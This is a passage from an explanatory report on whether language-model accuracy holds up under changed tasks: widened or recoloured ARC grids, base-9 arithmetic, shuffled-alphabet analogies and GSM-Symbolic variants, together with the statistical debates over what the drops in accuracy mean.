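These rules agree on every three-by-three grid. Only 27 such inputs exist, and a solver could study all of them without learning which rule RE-ARC uses. Answering yellow here is not a mistake in reasoning, because the demonstrations don't show what to do with a wider row. A single demonstration containing a nine-cell row with its third cell grey would show which rule is correct.

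Other rules extend more easily to larger grids. "Remove the top and bottom objects" means the same thing on a grid of ten rows or thirty. A larger grid is therefore a fair test of robustness only for tasks where the demonstrations determine the answer at the new size.

The same problem affects a result from PotARCin. Beger and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write a Python program for the rule in each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They ran each program on the original pairs and a few hundred ARC-GEN examples. The models passed all five of the benchmark's tests on 21% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model. This program test was one of the five, so the programs must have passed at least that often. On the broader RE-ARC versions, the pass rate was roughly 3%.

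Programs known to be correct for the original tasks do almost as badly as the models on RE-ARC examples. Moffitt tested the solution programs that come with BARC, another generator of ARC-like tasks. They passed on all 108 of their tasks with ARC-GEN examples but on only 4 (3.7%) with RE-ARC examples. Since these programs implement the rules of the original tasks, their failures must come from the way RE-ARC extends those tasks. The low score on the extended tasks is therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned badly.

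Strict scoring may lower the figure further. PotARCin treats all the samples for a program as one test. If a single wrong output fails the test, a program that is right on 95% of RE-ARC examples has only an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

Some of the failures could still reflect real brittleness. A program for the rectangle task might look only for pink rectangles, because every demonstration has pink ones. Most people would probably give a blue rectangle a green border too, even though the demonstrations don't require it. The 3% figure combines cases like this with cases like a85d4709. Giving people the same widened tasks would help separate them, since a version that people answer in several ways is probably ambiguous.

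### Small models on larger grids

In a85d4709, the grid changes between the demonstrations and the test input. The grid can also change between a model's training and its test, with new demonstrations that show the rule at the new size. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used ARC-TGI to test this second case in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*.

They trained three small models on ARC-TGI tasks. These are not frontier systems, and two of them have only about two billion parameters.

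- Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, which handles the prompt and the answer as one continuous sequence. Most chatbots work this way.
- Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion of them for any one token, or piece of text.
- T5Gemma, with about two billion parameters, is an encoder-decoder model. One part of it reads the whole prompt, and another part writes the answer.

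The study consisted of more than 1,000 training and test runs, 624 of them to find good training settings. For the grid-size experiment, Nishat and colleagues selected 123 task families. Each family contains the tasks that one generator produces from a single rule. They trained each model on either small grids, up to 15 by 15, or larger ones, with 50 examples per family. They then tested each model at both sizes on 20 new examples from each of 118 families.

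| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65% | 51.4% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| Encoder-decoder | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45% |

When trained on small grids and tested on large ones, the decoder-only model's accuracy fell by 44.2 percentage points, or almost two thirds. The encoder-decoder model's accuracy fell by about nine tenths. After training on large grids, the decoder-only model solved 65% of them, so they were not simply too hard for a model of this size.

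A drop this large could occur even if the model still knew the rule, because larger grids have more cells to get wrong. Suppose all its errors on small grids were independent mistakes in single cells, and it made them at the same rate on larger grids. A score of 68.5% on 10-by-10 grids would then imply a score of about 22% on 20-by-20 grids, which have four times as many cells. The observed score was 24.3%. This calculation is only an illustration, since the real grids varied in size and some errors surely came from misunderstanding the rule.

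In the other direction, from large grids to small ones, the decoder-only model's accuracy fell from 65% to 51.4%. Slips can't explain this drop, because small grids offer fewer chances to slip. If slips had caused all the model's errors on large grids, its accuracy should have risen to about 90% on small ones. Some of what the model learned from large grids apparently did not carry over to small ones, even though the rules were the same.

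The encoder-decoder model was the exception, doing better on small grids even after training on large ones. Long prompts may have been a problem for it, since its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) holds about 8,000 tokens, compared with almost 33,000 for the decoder-only model. In a separate experiment, the encoder-decoder model's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 23.4% as the number of demonstrations rose from one to four, while the decoder-only model's rose from 36.7% to 51.9%. Nishat and colleagues consider prompt length a plausible cause but can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the models.

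#### Uneven skill across rules

High average scores came from a minority of the rules. Of 191 families that the models had been trained on, the decoder-only model scored above 80% on about 50, while many others stayed near zero. The standard deviation of its accuracy across families was 35 percentage points. This is far more than the nine or so points that random variation would have produced, with 30 test examples per family, if the model had been equally likely to succeed in every family.

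When Nishat and colleagues raised the number of training families from 60 to 193, the decoder-only model's accuracy on the same 50 test families rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, but accuracy clearly improved on only 19 of them.

The models also did better when they wrote a program instead of the output grid. The mixture-of-experts model rose from 33.7% to 59.0%, and the decoder-only model from 44.3% to 52.3%. A program can fill hundreds of cells with a short loop, so it avoids many copying errors. The improvement may also reflect the large amount of Python code that such models are trained on before fine-tuning.

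#### From practised rules to original ARC tasks

Performance was far worse on the original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which mostly have rules that the models had not practised.

| Model | Best score on practised families | Best score on original ARC tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 54.4% | 3.5% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 32.8% | 2.75% |
| Encoder-decoder | 21.1% | 2.0% |

Even these low scores on the original tasks overstate the models' accuracy, because Nishat and colleagues tested each model at several points in its training and reported the highest result. The decoder-only model's score varied between 0.25% and 3.5% (1 to 14 of the 400 tasks), with no steady improvement. The scores on practised families are also the best of many runs, and the researchers had used the same examples to choose the training settings.

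The comparison shows that a model can score above 50% on new versions of rules it was trained on and still solve almost none of the original ARC puzzles. The drop doesn't measure robustness to changed grids, because the rules changed too. Nishat and colleagues also acknowledge that the original tasks are harder than the generated ones.

The study has other limits. It included only one model of each type, so it can't show that one architecture is better than another. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. They examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the prompt influence each step, on only a few selected tasks, and they call those findings exploratory. They do not claim that the models lack abstract reasoning. The results also don't predict how a much larger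 model would handle a change in grid size, especially one already trained on grids of every size.

### Ten test grids for one rule

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight larger reasoning models without training them further on the tasks. The models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. The researchers generated 1,600 new tasks based on the 16 concepts of ConceptARC. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test grids, which vary in such things as the objects' colours and arrangement.

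The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If Qwen3.5-27B had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each task, it would have solved all ten on about 63%. The actual result lies between these figures, so many of its correct answers came from tasks on which it also made mistakes.

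Part of this inconsistency may be random variation between runs. Accuracy also depended heavily on the concept. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of grids for "center" but only 33% for "count" and 40% for "order".

The leading commercial models may be more consistent than these open models, but in PotARCin, GPT-5.4 still failed at least one of ten further rounds of tests on 15 of 20 tasks it had previously passed.

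### Other symbols for the colours

A much simpler change leaves every object where it is and alters only how the grid is written. In their study of performance and competence, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, a question mark for 1 and an ampersand for 2. They changed the demonstrations and the test grid in the same way, so the demonstrations still showed the rule. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks from both versions of ARC, with medium reasoning effort and the same prompt, and ran each condition twice.

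| Tasks | Run | Digits | Symbols | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 points |

The ARC-AGI-1 result is unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error on the drop is about three points, and even the better run with symbols was ten points below the worse run with digits. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 public tasks, so the standard error is about five points and the drop in the first run could easily be noise. If the average drop of eight points is real, GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its accuracy, a larger proportion than on ARC-AGI-1.

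Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. Gemini 3 Deep Think's mention of "Green (3)" also supports this explanation. If they are right, part of GPT-5.2's score comes from familiarity with those digits and would disappear on an equivalent puzzle that used other symbols.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had trouble reading a grid of punctuation marks, which could happen even if it had never trained on ARC. Punctuation marks have other uses in text and computer code, and a model may split a row of them into tokens less regularly than a row of digits. Shuffling the ten digits among themselves would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it would break the link between 3 and green but keep the characters the same. If accuracy fell just as far, familiarity with ARC's colour code would be the better explanation.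 If accuracy barely changed, the cause would be the punctuation or the loss of digits itself.

Beger and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It covers one model at one level of effort, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models that may do better. Still, the experiment is a cleaner test than widening the grid in one respect, because replacing every symbol consistently can't make the rule ambiguous. It also keeps the grid as text, whereas switching to images would also test the model's ability to interpret images.

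### Training on recoloured and rotated copies

Developers can make a model less sensitive to such changes by training it on altered copies of each task, a method called data augmentation. In the two-by-two puzzle from the start of the report, a single 1 becomes a grid full of 1s. A developer can make one copy that replaces every 1 with a 5, another that replaces every 1 with an 8, and so on, making the same change in the demonstrations, the test input and the answer. Training then favours filling the grid with whichever colour is present, because that works on every copy, while writing 1s fails on almost all of them.

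Put formally, let g(D, x) be the model's answer to test input x after demonstrations D, and let π be a recolouring. A model that handles recolouring perfectly satisfies

g(πD, πx) = π g(D, x)

In other words, recolouring the puzzle and then solving it gives the same grid as solving it and then recolouring the answer. Training on copies pushes a model towards this property but does not guarantee it. The same equation applies to rotations and reflections.

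Recoloured and reoriented copies of a task are easy to make. A task with three colours besides black can be recoloured in 504 ways if black stays the same. Each version can appear in eight orientations (four rotations and their mirror images), which gives up to 4,032 copies. According to Beger and colleagues, the top program in the 2024 ARC Prize competition combined extensive augmentation with a fine-tuned language model and further training during the test.

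The developer has to transform the whole task in the same way. Rotating only one demonstration of "remove the top and bottom objects" by a quarter turn would make it show the left and right objects disappearing, which would contradict the others. Hodel notes that fixed schemes of this kind can break examples and add little variety, so he built new examples from scratch. Rotating the whole task avoids the contradiction but changes the rule to "remove the leftmost and rightmost objects", so it teaches a model to take the direction from the demonstrations. Recolouring this task leaves its rule unchanged.

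Augmentation also covers only the changes the developer thought to include. Shuffling digits doesn't train a model on ampersands, and rotating a grid doesn't change its number of cells. A model trained on such copies could pass a recolouring test with almost no drop in accuracy and still fail when the grid doubles in width, as Nishat and colleagues' models did after training only on small grids.

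## Does accuracy hold when a familiar convention changes?

When Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with punctuation, the demonstrations still showed GPT-5.2 how each puzzle worked. A counterfactual task gives a model less help. The prompt states an unusual convention, such as counting in base 9, and the model has to apply it to a procedure it already knows. Language models from 2022 to early 2024 lost much of their accuracy on such tasks, including some that people found easy. Researchers disagreed about whether this drop showed poor reasoning, and their debate was mostly about puzzles made of letters.

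### Eleven tasks under two sets of conventions

The standard method comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested models on eleven tasks, each under its usual convention and at least one altered version. The tasks included adding two-digit numbers, running Python programs, placing objects on a map, fingering guitar chords and judging chess openings. The models were 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. Each model answered with and without an instruction to think step by step.

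The earlier sum, 27 + 62, is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the units add up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, so we do the same again. We can check this in base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56. They add up to 81, which is 100 in base 9. A model that added in base 10 out of habit would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

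GPT-4's scores on three of the tasks, with step-by-step reasoning, show how large the drops were.

| Task | Changed convention | Usual convention | Changed convention score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 in place of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program does | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a four-move chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start on each other's squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

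The other models did worse in base 9. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% to 9.8% and Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%.

### Did the models understand the new convention?

A model might fail in base 9 simply because it ignored the instruction or didn't know what it meant. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that has different answers under the two conventions. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given number. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. For programming, they used very short programs, such as one that gets item 4 of the string "qrstu". The answer is "u" in ordinary Python and "t" in the changed language.

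GPT-4 passed 90% of the base-9 checks. If it had misread the base equally often when adding, and made no other errors, it would have scored about 90% on the sums. It scored 38.6%, so misreading the prompt can't be the main cause of its errors. The chess result is even clearer. GPT-4 always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started, but it was only 53.6% accurate at judging whether openings were legal. With 400 openings, half of them legal, that score is within the range that guessing could produce.

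The check is less conclusive for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9% of the checks for the changed programming language, so many of its errors there may have come from misunderstanding the prompt. Even for GPT-4, passing the check shows only that the model can use the convention in a simple case. Naming the next number requires only adding 1, whereas the addition task requires adding two full numbers and keeping track of the columns. Wu and colleagues say they relied on intuition to decide what counted as a simpler question.

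The changed tasks may also be inherently harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. A musician asked for the fifth note of a familiar tune in an unfamiliar key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but did not test people. They suppose that people could manage the new conventions if given more time.

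### Signs of partial skill

GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks. In the card game SET, for example, a player has to find the card that completes a group of three. GPT-4 picked the right card 100% of the time under the normal rules and 61% of the time after Wu and colleagues changed the rule about the number on the cards. Guessing among the ten remaining cards would succeed about 10% of the time.

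GPT-4's accuracy depended partly on how common the new convention was, as its addition scores show. The scores also show how much examples helped.

| Base | Answer straight away | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

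Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16, so a model trained on web text has seen far more of those. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, though the advantage in base 8 almost disappeared when it reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that has memorized some answers may make more mistakes when it has to spell out how to reach them.

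The map task gives a cleaner comparison. Swapping north with south should be as hard as swapping east with west, because each swap flips one axis. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly 71% of the time after the north–south swap but only 23% after the east–west swap, compared with 98% on a normal map. Wu and colleagues point out that some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down, so models may have seen the north–south swap before. The guitar results are weaker evidence that familiarity helps. GPT-4 did best in drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, but when it reasoned step by step, it got only two more chords right out of 120 than in the next-best tuning.

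Models that did better under the usual conventions mostly did better under the changed ones too, and GPT-4 got worse in every base as the numbers grew longer. From two-digit to four-digit sums, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks are still informative, and that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. Memorized answers alone can't explain the base-10 scores, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 more likely had a procedure for addition that worked much better in the base it had seen most in training.

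One of the exceptions to the pattern was PaLM-2's score, which rose from 84% on the normal map to 91% when the map was rotated 180 degrees. The same rotation lowered GPT-4's score from 98% to 9%.

Worked examples helped GPT-4 a great deal. After sixteen of them, it solved 88.4% of the base-9 sums, so it could evidently carry out the procedure. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. A model can also learn the new convention from the examples, so this version of the test measures learning as well as robustness.

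A model could get around some changes in convention by turning the problem back into the familiar one. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues rewrote true premises to contradict common sense, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model could reverse the replacement and solve the original problem, which may be why GPT-4's drop in accuracy was fairly small, from 98.8% to 82.7%. No such substitution works for base 9, because changing when a column carries changes the calculation itself.

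### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The dispute over letter strings added a comparison with people, which Wu and colleagues' study lacked. It began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings, where abc might change to abd. On most types of letter-string problem, GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without direct training.

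Letter-string puzzles appear on several websites, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried to rule this out by shuffling the alphabet. (Damian Hodel is not the Hodel who built RE-ARC.) In their prompt, the first half of the new alphabet was x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half was a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

Suppose that b f z t changes to b f z n, and the task is to change p d i c in the same way. In the new alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive letters, so the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one". The letter after c in this alphabet is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d, and one who simply replaced the last letter with n would answer p d i n.

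Hodel and West also changed the step size from one letter to two. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters. In these, every letter of the answer is already in the question, so the model doesn't have to find a new one in the alphabet.

Webb saw these results before Hodel and West had tested any people, and he objected that the new problems would be much harder for people too. Hodel and West then gave the problems to 121 University of Washington students, whose accuracy stayed close to its level on the original problems. Webb's objection therefore doesn't hold for these problems and these students.

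It is less clear how much of GPT-3's drop came from the alphabet alone. Hodel and West tested the shuffled alphabet with steps of one letter, but they treated this as a comprehension check, which GPT-3 passed if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. A model could lose 70% of its accuracy and still pass, so this is a much looser check than asking the model which letter comes next.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They made 28 new alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with 263 people recruited online, who each solved 14 problems. To check comprehension, they asked for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous one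 97% of the time even in alphabets with moved letters.

Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. These averages include the ordinary alphabet, so they don't measure how much accuracy fell when the alphabet changed. Lewis and Mitchell's charts show that people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols.

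The contrast was smaller on harder problems, where the second string might also run backwards, contain distracting letters or consist of numbers. With three such complications, people solved 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%. Neither score changed much from one alphabet to another, but scores that low have little room to fall. With one complication, people also did much worse when symbols replaced letters, so they were robust only on problems they found easy.

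### Was counting the problem?

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replies to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. It argues that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To see how t relates to n, a solver has to find their positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. In the puzzle above, the letters b f z t are at positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the last is replaced by the letter at position 10. The letters p d i c are at positions 21, 22, 23 and 24, so the last is replaced by the letter at position 25, which is s. A model that understood the analogy but miscounted would still get the answer wrong.

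Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run code. Without being told to use code for counting, it often wrote a few lines to look up the letters' positions. It did about as well as roughly 200 people recruited online when it could use code, and clearly worse when it couldn't. Readers can calculate its accuracy with code from the errors the paper lists, since there were ten problems of each type at each step size.

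| Problem type | Correct with steps of one letter | Correct with steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort the letters | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
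| All types | 67% | 50% |

The most informative result comes from extending a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 failed nine times, each time assuming the step was one instead of using code to measure it. It succeeded once, when it did use code. This is good evidence that miscounting caused some of the errors.

Difficulty with counting can't explain all of GPT-4's errors, because it failed every problem with a letter out of place even when it could count. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors followed a rule that fitted the example but wasn't the intended one. In one of their sorting problems, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, while swapping the second and fourth letters gives h a q r j. Errors of this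 kind made up 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data, close to GPT-4's 46%.

However, the comparison with and without code is flawed because the prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while in the version with code the model could also reason at length first, and usually did. The improvement might have come from the code, the extra reasoning or both. A third version, with reasoning but no code, would have separated the two effects. The version with code also used only 120 problems. At that sample size, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the test could have missed a modest gap between GPT-4 and people.

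Memorized answers are a less likely explanation. Hodel and West published their problems before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, so its training data could have included them. But when using code, the model did about equally well on a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues created.

Lewis and Mitchell argue that these problems do not require counting. To solve the p d i c puzzle, one only has to look in the list for what follows t and what follows c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. GPT-4's perfect score on the next-letter check supports this for steps of one letter, since it shows that the model could find a neighbour when asked. To solve the puzzle, though, the model first had to notice that being neighbours was what mattered. Counting is a more plausible obstacle for steps of two. Webb and colleagues found that these problems were harder for people too,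 although Hodel and West's students had coped with them.

Both sides agree that GPT-4 without code lost accuracy when the alphabet changed, but they disagree about which of its abilities fell short. If Webb and colleagues are right, the failures are little evidence about the model's ability to reason by analogy, but users would still have found its answers less reliable with an unfamiliar alphabet.

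### Moving the blank

Counting is a poor explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. The original study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu included digit matrix puzzles loosely modelled on Raven's test. In a simple one, the rows were 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank. The blank was always at the bottom right. Webb and colleagues cited these puzzles as evidence against memorization because they had invented the format themselves.

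Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position, so a row might read 8, blank, 8. In a separate test, they kept the blank in its usual place and replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Blank in a random position | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind them when the blank moved. It correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix. GPT-3.5 did so in only six, so misunderstanding where the blank was may explain part of its drop. GPT-4 may have done worse because a blank at the end can be filled by continuing the text, as language models are trained to do, while a blank in the middle also requires using the text that follows it.

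Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected either model. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, lost about 14 points when Beger and colleagues made a similar change to ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The two results are compatible, since the ARC grids are larger and their rules more varied, but they show that a model can be robust to new symbols in one format and not in another. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) retrained only a model's input layer and found that how a puzzle is fed into the model can matter too.

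### What about reasoning models?

The models in these experiments are old. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and left tests of reasoning models to future work. The 2025 review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) both still cite Lewis and Mitchell's GPT results when they discuss unfamiliar alphabets.

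Newer models may show smaller drops in accuracy, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and many can run code. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the shuffled alphabet when it could do both, and worked examples more than doubled its score in base 9. But neither result measures how a reasoning model performs under a changed convention.

The closest result comes from a related puzzle. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on 100 matrix problems from a standard set and 100 from an extended set with a wider range of numbers.

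| | Standard set, range 10 | Extended set, range 100 | Extended set, range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, all problems | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| o3-mini, all problems | 86.6% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| o1, arithmetic | 79.7% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| o3-mini, arithmetic | 81.4% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, and with 100 problems per set, even o3-mini's drop of nearly six points could be due to chance. Arithmetic scores fell further, by about 12 points for o1 and 21 for o3-mini, so a steady average can hide a weakness in one kind of problem. Using larger numbers is a much milder change than using a new number base, because numbers in the hundreds surely appeared many times in the models' training data.

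It is therefore still unclear whether the drops in base 9 and in shuffled alphabets have shrunk or vanished in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The test material is easy to produce, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in the same five bases that Wu and colleagues used. Two-digit sums may now be too easy to reveal a drop, because a model could score nearly 100% in every base. Longer sums would be a better test. GPT-4 lost 15% of its accuracy in base 10 and 62% in base 9 when the sums went from two digits to four.

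## Does accuracy hold when maths problems get new numbers or wording?

Giving a problem new numbers, names or wording is a milder change than switching to base 9, because ordinary arithmetic still applies. School mathematics suits this kind of test because an experimenter can turn a problem into a template. For example, "Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. How old is Jung?" becomes "X is *a* and Y is *b* years older. How old is Y?", and the answer is always *a* + *b*. A program can then generate thousands of versions that require the same reasoning and calculate the answer to each.

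Word problems also have the advantage of stating the rule in the text, so new numbers don't make it ambiguous, as widening an ARC grid can. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, though, and much of the dispute about these tests is over whether they did.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They wrote templates for 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They filled in each template 50 times and arranged the resulting 5,000 variants into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every original question. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question and having them reason step by step.

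| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 points |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 points |

Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, and new numbers lowered their accuracy more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. All of these models are now old, but people still cite the results.

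### How much would scores vary by chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to the variation between the 50 test sets, which differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance would produce at least this much variation.

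Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The number it gets right then has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3

The highest and lowest of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so they would span about 13 points by chance.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the expected spread smaller. A model that always solves 80 of the 100 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 20 also averages 90%, but its standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 points, and its 50 scores would typically span only 10 points. A model that always solves 90 questions and never solves the other 10 would score exactly 90% every time.

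| Model | Standard deviation if all questions were equally hard | Observed standard deviation | Pairs of variants with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 4.9 points | 3.6 points | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 points | 3.4 points | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.1 points | 3.0 points | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 7% |

For all four models, the observed spread is smaller than the simple calculation predicts, as expected if some questions are harder than others. Ivanova and colleagues are therefore right that the spread is unsurprising for models with these average scores.

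The variation is still evidence of inconsistency. Mirzadeh and colleagues set these models to choose the most likely next token every time, so the same prompt should give the same answer. The variation must therefore come from the new names and numbers. The last column gives an estimate, based on the observed standard deviation, of how often a model would solve one variant of a question and fail another. For Gemma 2 9B, the estimate is 2 × 3.0² ÷ 100, or 18%. It would be 0% for a model that solved either every variant of a question or none of them.

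Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly argued, in reply to their critics, that a true reasoner who solves a question should still solve it when the names in it change, and showed that Gemma 2 9B often doesn't. Ivanova and colleagues had objected that people also make mistakes when they copy or add numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would very rarely make mistakes on problems this easy, but neither group tested people.

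### Was the drop real?

To test whether the drop was real, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's average over the 50 new sets with its score on the original questions, and treated the original score as exact. But that score comes from only one set of 100 questions, with numbers that somebody happened to choose. With other numbers, o1-preview could easily have scored 94% or 98%. The test counts only the uncertainty in the average over the 50 new sets. For o1-preview, that average has a standard error of about a quarter of a point, so a drop of 3.3 points looks far too large to be chance.

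When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions behind this analysis, but accept that their results are not significant under them.

Two of those four results may come from mistakes in the published table. It lists identical scores and standard deviations on the variants for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, although one scored 50% on the original questions and the other 33%. The same is true of the two versions of Llama 3 8B. Somebody probably copied the figures from one row to the other, in which case the base models' apparent changes of −24 and +14 points are meaningless.

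The significance test that Ivanova and colleagues used is weak because it treats the originals and the variants as unrelated questions. A paired test requires results for individual questions, which they didn't have. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 84 of 100 variants, one for each original. If the questions were unrelated, the standard error on this six-point drop would be nearly five points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

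A paired test compares a model's results on the original and altered versions of each question. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the drop is probably real, because six changes would all go in the same direction by chance only 3% of the time. If 13 went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, the net drop is still six questions, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

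Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this logic to all 50 variants of each question. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and estimated how much the odds of a correct answer changed between the original questions and their variants, allowing each question its own level of difficulty. They repeated this analysis 2,000 times on random selections of the question templates to see how much the estimate varied.

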